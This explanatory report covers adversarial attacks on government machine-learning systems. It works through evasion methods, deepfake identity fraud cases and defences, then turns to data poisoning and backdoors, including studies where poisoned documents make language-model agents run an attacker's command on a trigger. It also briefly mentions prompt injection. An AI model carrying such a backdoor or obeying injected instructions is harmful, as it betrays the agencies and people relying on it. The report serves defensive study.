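# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems in government

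## What is being attacked when a government uses machine learning?

Machine learning produces learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a person wrote. Public bodies use learned models to check identities, flag suspicious bills, rank tax returns for audit and help staff write. Many of these models work on material supplied by outsiders, some of whom would gain from a wrong answer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned models, and of defences against them. The field is older than the current interest in AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on training data back to 2006, when the target was software that learned to recognise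 computer worms.

### What public bodies use models for

Detailed figures exist for the United States, where the law requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet gone live. The total excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to report research projects, but the count would have risen by about 1,000 even without NASA. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision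 or action with serious effects.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which pays for the health care of older and poorer Americans, receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators. It runs about 250 models daily to flag suspicious billing, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), and the tax service uses models to choose which returns to audit first. The FBI uses AI to prioritise the tips that reach its offices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs, some of which help process benefits.

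The agency responsible for a decision often did not build the model behind it. Brookings found that contractors helped develop about 63% of the uses for which agencies disclosed how development was done, and 72% of those that were fully deployed.

State governments have moved quickly too, especially with AI that writes text. For *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed 51 state and territorial officers in the summer of 2025. Of these, 82% said that employees in their own organisation used generative AI tools in their daily work, up from 53% a year before. This is the share of technology offices where employees use the tools, not the share of state employees who use them. Most of the uses were internal, such as summarising legislation or reviewing code, though states had begun to offer chatbots to people asking about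 benefits and permits.

Since then, the tools have reached many ordinary staff. In April 2026, New York announced that it would extend an assistant based on Google's Gemini from a pilot of 1,200 people to its whole workforce of more than 100,000 (Sofi, *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*, 2026). Written rules have also spread. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that NASCIO's 2026 survey found an AI governance framework in 78% of states, up from 65%. Staff to apply the rules are scarcer. In a separate NASCIO survey of the officials who lead AI work in 33 states and territories, three quarters named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges.

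### How a model is made and used

Suppose a benefits office wants help in spotting fraudulent claims. (The office and its numbers are invented, and a real model would have many more inputs.) It starts from past claims that investigators have already settled. For each one it records how many other claims use the same bank account (x₁), how often the claimant changed address in the past year (x₂), and whether an employer confirmed the wages (x₃, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no). It also records a label y, which is 1 if the investigators found fraud and 0 if they did not. The model multiplies each entry by a number, adds the results to a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a score p between 0 and 1:

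z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The fitted numbers, here w₁, w₂, w₃ and b, are the weights. Training is the search for weights that give high scores to the fraudulent claims and low scores to the honest ones. The training program scores a past claim, compares the score with the label, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. For this kind of model the shift is

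new wⱼ = old wⱼ − η(p − y)xⱼ

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and b shifts in the same way, as if its entry were always 1.

Suppose the weights have reached 1.2, 0.5 and −2.0, with b at −1.0. The next claim in the training data shares its bank account with two others, and has one change of address and no confirmation from an employer. Then z = 2.4 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.9, and the score is 0.87. But investigators had found this claim honest, so y = 0. With η = 0.1, the first weight drops from 1.2 to about 1.03, the second from 0.5 to 0.41, and b from −1.0 to −1.09. The same claim would now score 0.80. Training repeats this step thousands of times to produce the finished model.

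That one claimant's record changed three of the four numbers. Anyone who can add false records to the training data can therefore change them too, and a trace of a genuine record may remain in the finished weights.

Deployment begins when the office fixes the weights and runs the model on new claims. The office sends every claim that scores above, say, 0.7 to an investigator. A person who can send inputs to the model and see its outputs has query access. An ordinary applicant has a limited form of it, since she submits a claim and eventually learns whether the office will pay. An agent who files claims for hundreds of clients learns more, and a partner organisation whose software receives the score itself learns even more. Anyone who copies the four weights has the model and can run it anywhere.

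A model like this, which outputs a label or a score, is predictive AI. Generative AI produces text, images or code. The language models behind chatbots are generative. They also consist of weights fitted to data, but they have billions of them. Their basic training task is to predict the next fragment of a text, and they answer a question by doing this repeatedly, adding each new fragment to the text so far. The same benefits office might use a language model to summarise a claimant's file for a caseworker. If the office also connects the model to tools that let it open records or send messages, the result is an agent. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on public services, reports that Maryland has deployed an AI agent with the company Anthropic to help residents apply for benefits.

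### The NIST taxonomy

An attacker might now target the benefits office's past claims, the model's weights, its scores on new claims, or the service as a whole. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and what the attacker knows. They also separate attacks during training from attacks on a deployed model.

An attack on availability aims to stop other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attacker might corrupt the training data so thoroughly that the model's scores become useless. In an energy-latency attack, which needs only query access, the attacker sends inputs that make a model do far more computation than usual, slowing it down or running up its owner's bill. An attacker can also make a system useless while it keeps running, by flooding its output with false alarms. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply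 Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, lists this among the new aims of attackers. At Medicare's volume of 4 million claims a day, an attacker who made one more claim in every hundred look suspicious would add 40,000 flags a day, or 80 for each investigator.

An attack on integrity makes the model produce the output that the attacker wants, such as a low fraud score for a fraudulent claim. The service as a whole may still appear to work normally. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information about the people in the training data or about the model itself. NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, for generative AI only. Developers build language models to refuse certain requests, and an attacker who bypasses those protections can use the model for harmful purposes. The victim of misuse may have no dealings with the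 agency.

NIST distinguishes six kinds of attacker capability. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's weights, the inputs to the deployed model, or the source code of the learning software, or may have query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker can insert training records but cannot choose their labels. In our benefits office, applicants fill in their own forms, so they control the inputs, and if the office later retrains on those forms, they also control a little of the training data. Investigators still decide which claims to label as fraud, so the label limit applies to the applicants. A contractor who builds the model may control everything on the list.

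Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the design of the model. An attacker who has the weights of the benefits model can see that a shared bank account counts for more than twice as much as a change of address (1.2 against 0.5). In a black-box attack, the attacker has little more than query access and would have to discover the same thing by submitting claims that differ in one entry and comparing the results. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which questions feed the score but not their weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they use interfaces that are open to ordinary users, and value white-box attacks chiefly as a test against the worst case. The worst case does occur, however, because a patient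 attacker who has a phone or camera with a model installed on it can extract and examine the model.

### Breaches, privacy attacks and stolen property

Officials and journalists tend to use broader labels, such as "cybersecurity breach", "privacy attack" and "theft of intellectual property". These describe the harm, or sometimes the department that has to deal with it, whereas the NIST terms describe what the attacker did. The table compares the two sets of terms.

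| Attack | What the attacker needs | Goal in the NIST taxonomy | Usual everyday label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: changing an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | Control of the input; query access helps | Integrity | Cybersecurity breach, or plain fraud |
| Poisoning: tampering with the training data, training process or weights | Control of some training data, the weights or the code | Integrity or availability | Cybersecurity breach |
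| Indirect prompt injection: placing instructions in material that a language model will read | Control of a document, message or web page | Availability, integrity or privacy | Cybersecurity breach, or data leak |
| Membership inference and training data extraction: learning who or what was in the training data | Query access | Privacy | Privacy attack |
| Model extraction: rebuilding a model from its answers | Query access | Privacy | Theft of intellectual property |

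The last row applies the word "privacy" to a model, which looks odd. Vassilev and colleagues explain that traditional computer security would speak of confidentiality, but researchers in adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as for secrets about the people in its training data. An official who reads that a system is vulnerable to "privacy attacks" therefore has to ask which secrets are at risk. They could be a claimant's medical history or a contractor's model weights, and different laws protect the two.

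The word "breach" causes a different problem because it suggests that someone got into a system. Prompt injection can lead to this if an assistant with access to case files gives them to an outsider. Evasion usually does not, since a false claim can score 0.2 instead of 0.9 without any change to the office's computers.

The labels also hide how one attack can prepare for another. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models Deployed in the Government* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who first extracts a model through its query interface, then studies the copy to plan an evasion attack with white-box knowledge. An agency might record the first step as a commercial dispute over a vendor's property and the second as benefit fraud, with nobody responsible for noticing that they are part of the same operation.

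### Attacks on models, on their computers, and with AI as the tool

All the attacks in the table act on a learned model. A conventional intrusion, by contrast, is unauthorised entry into a computer system through a software flaw, a misconfiguration or stolen credentials. The computers that run a model are as open to this as any others, but Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to the older classifications of cybersecurity. In a third group of cases, the attacker uses AI and the target may contain no learned model. Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026) summarises a survey of the chief information security officers of all 50 states and two territories. The officers pointed to deepfakes, AI agents that probe networks for weaknesses and adapt, and criminal services that sell AI-driven ransomware. Only 26% were very or extremely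 confident that their state's information was safe from cyber threats, down from 48% in 2022. Both figures concern state systems in general, so they are poor evidence about attacks on models.

Real incidents can combine the three. An intruder who steals an administrator's password and then alters the fraud model's weights has used a conventional intrusion to carry out a poisoning attack. A deepfake that deceives a caseworker on a video call is AI used as a tool, while the same deepfake shown to an automated face-matching system is also evasion. Some incidents that look like attacks on a model are ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram mention more than 100 malicious models that turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The file format allowed hidden code to run when someone loaded the file, and that code would do its damage even if the weights were sound.

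Smith and Ingram also think that a conventional cyberattack is often easier than an adversarial one. Many attacks in the academic literature depend on mathematical information about the model that a real attacker may not have, and some fail outside the laboratory. Someone who has already broken into the computers can slow the model down or change its output directly. This is a good reason not to treat every published attack as a present danger to an agency. However, the argument applies only to attackers who have broken in, and most people who deal with a government's models never try to do so.

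Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, who worked at the consultancy Accenture, argue that a machine-learning service can meet every security requirement and still be open to attack by its users through its normal interface. Government services commonly have to meet standards such as FedRAMP, the US programme for vetting cloud services. These standards cover common vulnerabilities, but a machine-learning service must also accept inputs from its users and give them results. A citizen who submits information to find out whether he qualifies for benefits is using the system as intended, but a dishonest one can use the same channel to look for inputs that produce a false result, or to learn about the model and its training data. In one of their examples, a broker for a government-backed loan scheme exploits a risk model without a stolen password or a software flaw. He queries the model repeatedly until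 he learns the level of risk below which a loan will not go to the collection agency, and uses that knowledge for profit.

Their evidence was limited to attacks that other researchers had published and hypothetical cases. They tested no government system and noted that government services did not yet use many machine-learning systems. The federal inventory shows that this has since changed, but Smith and Ingram wrote in 2025 that traditional security assessments often fail to address the risks specific to AI.

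How much a dishonest user can do depends on the details of the interface. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues assumed that the service may return a confidence value for every possible answer, but a benefits office that replies after three weeks with "approved" or "refused" reveals far less with each query. They also assumed that users cannot influence the model's weights, because training is over before the first user arrives. That assumption fails if an office retrains its model every year on the claims it has received.

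## How can someone fool a government's model without breaking into it?

A dishonest applicant who cannot change a model's weights still chooses what to put on the form, and evasion requires only that control over the input. An input altered to fool a model is called an adversarial example, and often the change is too small for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues trace early work on evasion to 1988, and by 2004 researchers were fooling spam filters not much more complicated than the benefits office's fraud model. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, models that pass an input through several layers of weighted sums.

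### Many small changes

Suppose the benefits office replaces its three-input model with one that has 100 inputs, all scaled to similar ranges. The new model computes

s = w·x + b

where w·x is each input times its weight, added up. The office flags a claim when s is above 0. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and one fraudulent claim scores 0.6.

The claimant now changes every input by 0.1, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change takes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 off the score. All 100 together take off 1.0, so the score falls to −0.4 and the office does not flag the claim. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically move the score by √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting this claim past the office.

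A model can handle typing errors and blurred scans well and still be fooled by someone who knows which way to change each input. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If the weights are of equal size, the effect of well-chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random changes grows only with its square root. A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale photograph has 10,000 inputs, so well-chosen changes have 100 times the effect of typical random ones.

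Benefit claims are harder to manipulate than photographs. Some inputs, such as the number of address changes, can only be whole numbers, and others, such as an employer's confirmation of wages, come from someone other than the claimant. If she controls only 20 of the 100 inputs, she has to change each by 0.3 to lower the score to 0, and her altered answers must still be consistent with each other. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty in network security, where attacks designed for images tend to produce inputs that could not exist.

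### The gradient method

The weights of a linear model show directly which way to push each input. In a neural network the effect of one input depends on all the others, so the attacker needs the gradient, which is a list of slopes. Each slope gives how fast the model's error, or loss, would rise if one input rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every input by the same small amount ε in whichever direction makes the error grow:

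x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

For the linear fraud model, the gradient is (p − y)w, where p is again the squeezed score and y is the true label. A fraudulent claim has y = 1, so p − y is negative and the attacker moves every input against the sign of its weight, as the claimant did above. This reverses training, because the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the claim to increase the error.

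The slopes of a neural network change as the input changes, so one large step can miss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and, after each one, pulls back any input value that has moved more than ε from where it started. The attacker can aim for any wrong answer or for a particular one. A person on a watch list only needs a camera system to fail to recognise him, but an impostor needs it to mistake him for one specific other person, which is usually harder. Researchers have also found single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, so an attacker does not have to compute a new one for each image. Carlini and Wagner showed that the method also works on sound by altering recordings very slightly so that a speech-recognition model transcribed them as any text they chose.

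### Attacks without the weights

Computing a gradient requires white-box knowledge, but an attacker with query access can estimate it. If the service returns a score, she changes one input slightly, sees how much the score changes, and repeats this for each of the other inputs. For the 100-input fraud model, this takes 101 queries, including one for the original claim. Images have far too many inputs for this, so practical attacks change many inputs at once and infer the useful direction from the results.

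If the service returns only a decision, the attacker can start with an input that already gets the answer she wants. She then changes it step by step towards the input she wants to submit, checking each time that the answer stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

Whether 1,000 queries is a small number depends on the agency. An office that takes three weeks to decide a claim would need more than 57 years to answer them one after another, and it might notice a claimant who applied that often. An automated identity check that replies in seconds lets an attacker make many more queries, unless it limits repeated attempts.

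An attacker may also be able to prepare the attack on her own model. She trains a substitute, computes adversarial examples on it with full white-box knowledge, and submits them to the real model. Some researchers trained the substitute on the target's own answers, making a rough copy of it, but others got results from several substitutes trained without querying the target. This works because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between their answers. Researchers used a substitute to evade a commercial email filter from Proofpoint. However, examples that fool the substitute do not reliably fool the target. Success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is, and an attacker who cannot query the target learns whether the examples work only when she uses them in a real attack.

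### Cameras and printed patterns

A person walking past a camera can wear or carry something that changes many pixels in the image, but cannot set the value of each one. The pattern must work from different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers simulate many such views and search for the pattern that causes the largest average error across them. Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as someone else. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs and made a model misread them.

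Software that finds people in a video is harder to fool than software that labels a whole picture, because it examines many overlapping regions at different scales and the attacker has to fool it in all of them. Thys and colleagues did this in 2019 with a printed patch, and Sehatbakhsh and colleagues based one of their government scenarios on the result. In the scenario, an agency has to keep people out of a wildlife reserve or a hazardous area. Patrols and hours of watching footage are expensive, so the agency installs a model that raises an alarm when a person, but not an animal, appears on camera. An intruder who knows which neural network the agency uses avoids setting off the alarm by holding a particular picture while walking past.

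The scenario is hypothetical. To design the patch, the intruder needs the neural network the agency uses, or one similar enough that the patch works on both. A guard watching would see a person carrying a strange picture, so the danger comes mostly from the agency's decision to stop having people watch the footage. The savings that justified the system depend on that decision.

### ID.me and the man in the wig

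The best-documented American case involves ID.me, a private company that checks identities for public agencies. During the pandemic, states used it to screen claims for unemployment benefits. An applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and a model measures how similar the two faces are (a one-to-one match). According to ID.me, a separate one-to-many check compares selfies across accounts to catch one person enrolling under several names. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that applicants who lacked documents or looked suspicious might also have to join a recorded video call.

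In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool these checks, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures or videos of someone else to the camera. The count includes only attempts that the company noticed, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. ID.me also had a commercial interest in the scale of the problem. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* complained that the company had never produced evidence for its claim that fraudsters had taken $400 billion in unemployment benefits.

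Between October 2020 and December 2021, a New Jersey man got through repeatedly, using stolen personal data to file at least 180 claims in California. Vassilev and colleagues give an early figure of $2.5 million for the scheme. The U.S. Attorney's Office release *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* gives higher final figures, stating that he sought over $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million. His sentence, in May 2023, also covered a separate loan fraud.

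He submitted counterfeit driving licences that carried the victims' details and photographs of his own face in various wigs, a method that had little in common with gradient-based attacks. Because the selfie and the licence both showed his face, even a perfect face-matching model would have approved him. ID.me failed instead at checking the document and searching for duplicates. According to a Washington Post account of the criminal complaint, quoted by Techdirt, ID.me's systems missed bogus accounts, created around the same day, that showed the same face in a curly wig.

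ID.me drew the opposite conclusion from the case. Its investigators had identified the man and referred him to the authorities. He had registered more than 300 devices and phone numbers in other people's names, and the company argued that once a criminal has a victim's data, a phone and an identity document, only the selfie can protect the victim. This overstates the selfie's importance, because an agency could also have looked for repeated phone numbers. Frank on Fraud, a fraud specialist's blog, reports that the man used the same ones across many applications, a pattern that can be found without face recognition.

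Stricter matching would not have stopped him, and it would turn away more genuine applicants. The office that sets the threshold for a match has to choose between that and accepting more impostors. Human Rights Watch's *Facial recognition problems denying US workers unemployment lifeline* (2021) describes a Texas woman who was on food stamps and seemed to be eligible for unemployment benefits. The state refused her in February 2021 because she had failed the automated identity check.

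### From masks to deepfakes

Many services added liveness checks, which ask the user to blink or turn her head, to stop people from holding up a photograph. Fraudsters in China had found a way around these checks before the pandemic. Prosecutors in Shanghai described a group, active since 2018, that bought high-definition photographs and personal data on the black market and used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. A modified phone then sent the video to the government's tax platform in place of its camera feed. The platform accepted the faces, which let the group's shell company issue fake tax invoices.

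Specialists call this an injection attack, as opposed to a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows something to a working camera. The fraudsters tampered with a phone they held themselves, so they did not need to break into the tax authority's computers. The amount lost is uncertain. MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, refers to losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition, presumably the same case. But South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives a similar sum, 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), as the value written on the fake invoices, and the tax lost would be only part of that.

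The Chinese group had to prepare each video in advance, but face-swapping software can now follow the attacker's movements during a live call. In 2026, Spanish police arrested a man whom they accuse of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates, which he could have used to sign documents in those people's names. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* reports that he also used special lighting to imitate the security features of identity documents. A brief lag in the video exposed him by showing his real face.

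These tools have also become cheap. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that the security company Group-IB found criminals charging $10 to $50 for a deepfake image service, and counted 8,065 deepfake injection attempts against one financial institution between January and August 2025. Buyers also need little skill. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a university student who bought face-forgery tools online, passed payment platforms' face checks and helped steal over 50,000 yuan.

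A gang in Brazil used deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks to get into about 3,000 accounts on gov.br, the national portal for public services, according to *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025). Some of the faces it used belonged to dead people whose accounts gave access to benefits, Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2025) reported.

The growth rate of such fraud is uncertain because most figures come from companies that sell protection against it. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) repeats a finding by one of them, Entrust, that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year, but improvements to a company's detector could also increase the number of detections it reports.

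Testers at the biometrics firm iProov used widely available software to inject a face-swap and complete an identity check under a false name, according to Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*. The US Department of Homeland Security runs its own trials of remote identity checks. When it tested seven vendors' tools for validating documents, the results ranged from "qualified success to abysmal failure", according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*. The department has since extended its trials to deepfakes and AI-generated documents, as Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*.

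### What the defences cost

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, but other researchers have broken most of them. Vassilev and colleagues mention one group that defeated 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that got around 13 defences of various kinds. Developers had often tested their defences only against existing attacks, and the defences failed against new attacks designed to beat them. Three approaches have held up better, but all of them reduce accuracy, require more computation, or both.

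In the 100-input fraud model, accuracy falls because the office has to flag more honest claims. A claimant who can move every input by 0.1 can lower her score by 1.0. To still catch every claim that would have scored above 0, the office would have to flag everything above −1.0. Suppose the scores of honest claims follow a bell curve with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Out of 10,000 honest claims, the office would then flag about 1,590 instead of 230.

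Adversarial training aims for a better trade-off by changing the model's weights. At each training step, the program alters its own examples to fool the model, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer on the altered versions. The model learns to rely less on patterns that are easy to exploit, but some of those patterns were useful for ordinary cases, so accuracy on unaltered data usually falls. Training is also slower. If the program takes ten attack steps for each example, it does about eleven times the usual work. The protection is best against the kind of change used in training.

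Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee. The office makes many copies of a claim, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority answer. If a share p of the copies gets that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, then in a two-way decision no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares.

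With σ = 0.5, the fraudulent claim that scored 0.6 is flagged in about 88% of its noisy copies, which gives R = 0.6. Moving all 100 inputs by 0.05 is a change of size 0.5, which the guarantee covers, and the score falls only to 0.1. Moving them all by 0.1 is a change of size 1.0, which is outside the guarantee and defeats the model. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also blurs the details that separate honest claims from fraudulent ones. The office can only estimate p, a good estimate may take hundreds or thousands of runs per claim, and some claims will get no useful guarantee.

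Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. For a linear model, the proof takes one line. The worst possible attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is 10ε in this example, so a score of 0.6 is safe if ε is below 0.06. Neural networks are much harder to verify. Many consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and a small network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out most of these without checking each one, or calculate a range of possible values for each layer. The second method is faster but may fail to certify a safe input. Vassilev and colleagues find formal verification promising but limited by the computing power it needs, the size of network it can handle and the mathematical operations it supports. In March 2025 they still called it an open problem to build models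 that resist evasion without losing accuracy.

Agencies need to know the test conditions to interpret a robustness percentage. The figure is usually the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may change each one by up to a stated amount. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, argue that these evaluations tend to leave out how a system is deployed and whether a real attacker could carry out the attack. In the identity frauds, for example, a guarantee against small pixel changes would have given no protection, because a mask or a deepfake is more than a slightly altered picture of the fraudster.

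Identity services therefore need other defences, such as software that checks whether a video came from the device's camera, and documents with cryptographic signatures that a forger cannot reproduce. Liveness checks also remain in use, but stricter ones exclude some of the people they are meant to protect. Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems* describes a study of 219 Reddit posts and interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people. Many could not complete selfie and liveness checks without help. Some shared sensitive information with sighted helpers, and others fell back on telephone verification, which an attacker can fool with a cloned voice.

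## How can a model be corrupted through its training data or its supplier?

Unlike evasion, which leaves the model unchanged, poisoning changes the model's weights, so it can affect every case the model later decides. The attacker's goal determines how much she has to corrupt and how likely the owner is to notice.

### Degrading a model or changing chosen answers

The crudest attacks aim to make the whole model useless. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. In their attack, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words. When recipients mark it as spam, the filter starts to treat those words as suspicious and blocks legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could ruin the filter. Routine performance checks usually reveal this kind of attack because it lowers accuracy for everyone.

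Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a few chosen cases and can leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged. A focused version of the SpamBayes attack blocked particular emails, and a company could use such an attack to keep a rival's bid from reaching a procurement office. An attacker who controls the labels can add records that resemble her own case but carry the wrong label. Applicants to the benefits office can't do this because they don't control the labels, but they can still do harm.

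In the three-input fraud model, training on one honest claim that shared a bank account with two others cut the weight on shared accounts from 1.2 to 1.03. A gang could produce such claims on purpose by recruiting people with real entitlements and having all the money paid into one account. Investigators would rightly label the claims honest. After three training steps on claims like this, the weight falls to 0.72, and the score for a claim with the same entries falls from 0.87 to 0.62. The office investigates only claims that score above 0.7, so it would no longer investigate the gang's fraudulent claims.

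Past frauds that used shared accounts would raise the weight again during training. The gang's poisoned records have to outweigh those frauds, but not the whole data set. Vassilev and colleagues report that, in attacks on a subgroup generally, the number of poisoned records needed grows with the size of the subgroup. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that poisoning can also make a model memorise more of its training data, which can strengthen later privacy attacks.

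### Planting a backdoor

A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a trigger. Suppose the fraud model has a fourth input, x₄, which is 1 if the form contains a certain odd spelling and 0 otherwise, and training on poisoned records has given x₄ a weight of −6. On every form without the spelling, w₄x₄ is 0, so the backdoor doesn't change the score and tests on ordinary claims cannot reveal it. Adding the spelling to a claim that scores 0.87 lowers z from 1.9 to 1.9 − 6 = −4.1 and the score to 0.02.

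In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) corrupted image classifiers through their training data. They began with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed the label to a digit of their choice, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. That corner was dark in every ordinary image, so the bright pixel appeared only with the false label. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, but the network gave the false label to more than 99.9% of images with the bright pixel.

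They then used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored networks misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The attacker can choose any sticker because she has trained the model to respond to it, whereas the stickers in the previous section had to exploit weaknesses that an untampered model happened to have.

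Retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues gave the American network new final layers and trained them on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the model might do. The new network correctly classified 75% of clean images but only 62% of images with the trigger. The effect was much weaker than in the original attack, but a user who retrained the network this way would have done nothing wrong and would have had no reason to look for a backdoor.

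### How many documents does it take?

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text to poison it. Language models train on billions of words, mostly from the web, so poisoning a large one would take an impractical number of documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of a normal passage, a trigger phrase and a stretch of gibberish.

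The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

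Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour chosen because it is easy to measure. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, and leading models are much larger. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study shows that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a simple behaviour in a raw model, but it does not show how much would be needed to corrupt the assistant that an agency buys.

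In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on data that included poisoned documents, which imitated manuals, forum answers and similar texts. These documents stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a certain command, which would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers then put the models through clean post-training and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer.

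The backdoor survived when the poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about half a million documents. One trigger was any file path that contained a particular company's name, so the victim's own request could set it off. With that trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

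Ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study had only a faint effect here, so 250 is clearly not enough in every case. In 161 fine-tuning runs, *SilentCall* (2026) likewise found no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but working backdoors became common from about 1,000. The count mattered more than the share, as in the 2025 study, but a harder behaviour needed a higher count. Clean data also helps the attacker, because without enough of it the model misbehaves even when the trigger is absent, which makes it easy to catch.

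Larger models may be easier to poison. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger worked on 13% of prompts in the smallest model and 93% in the largest, although all were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. The researchers could not afford to test models close to the size of commercial ones.

### Ways into a government's training data

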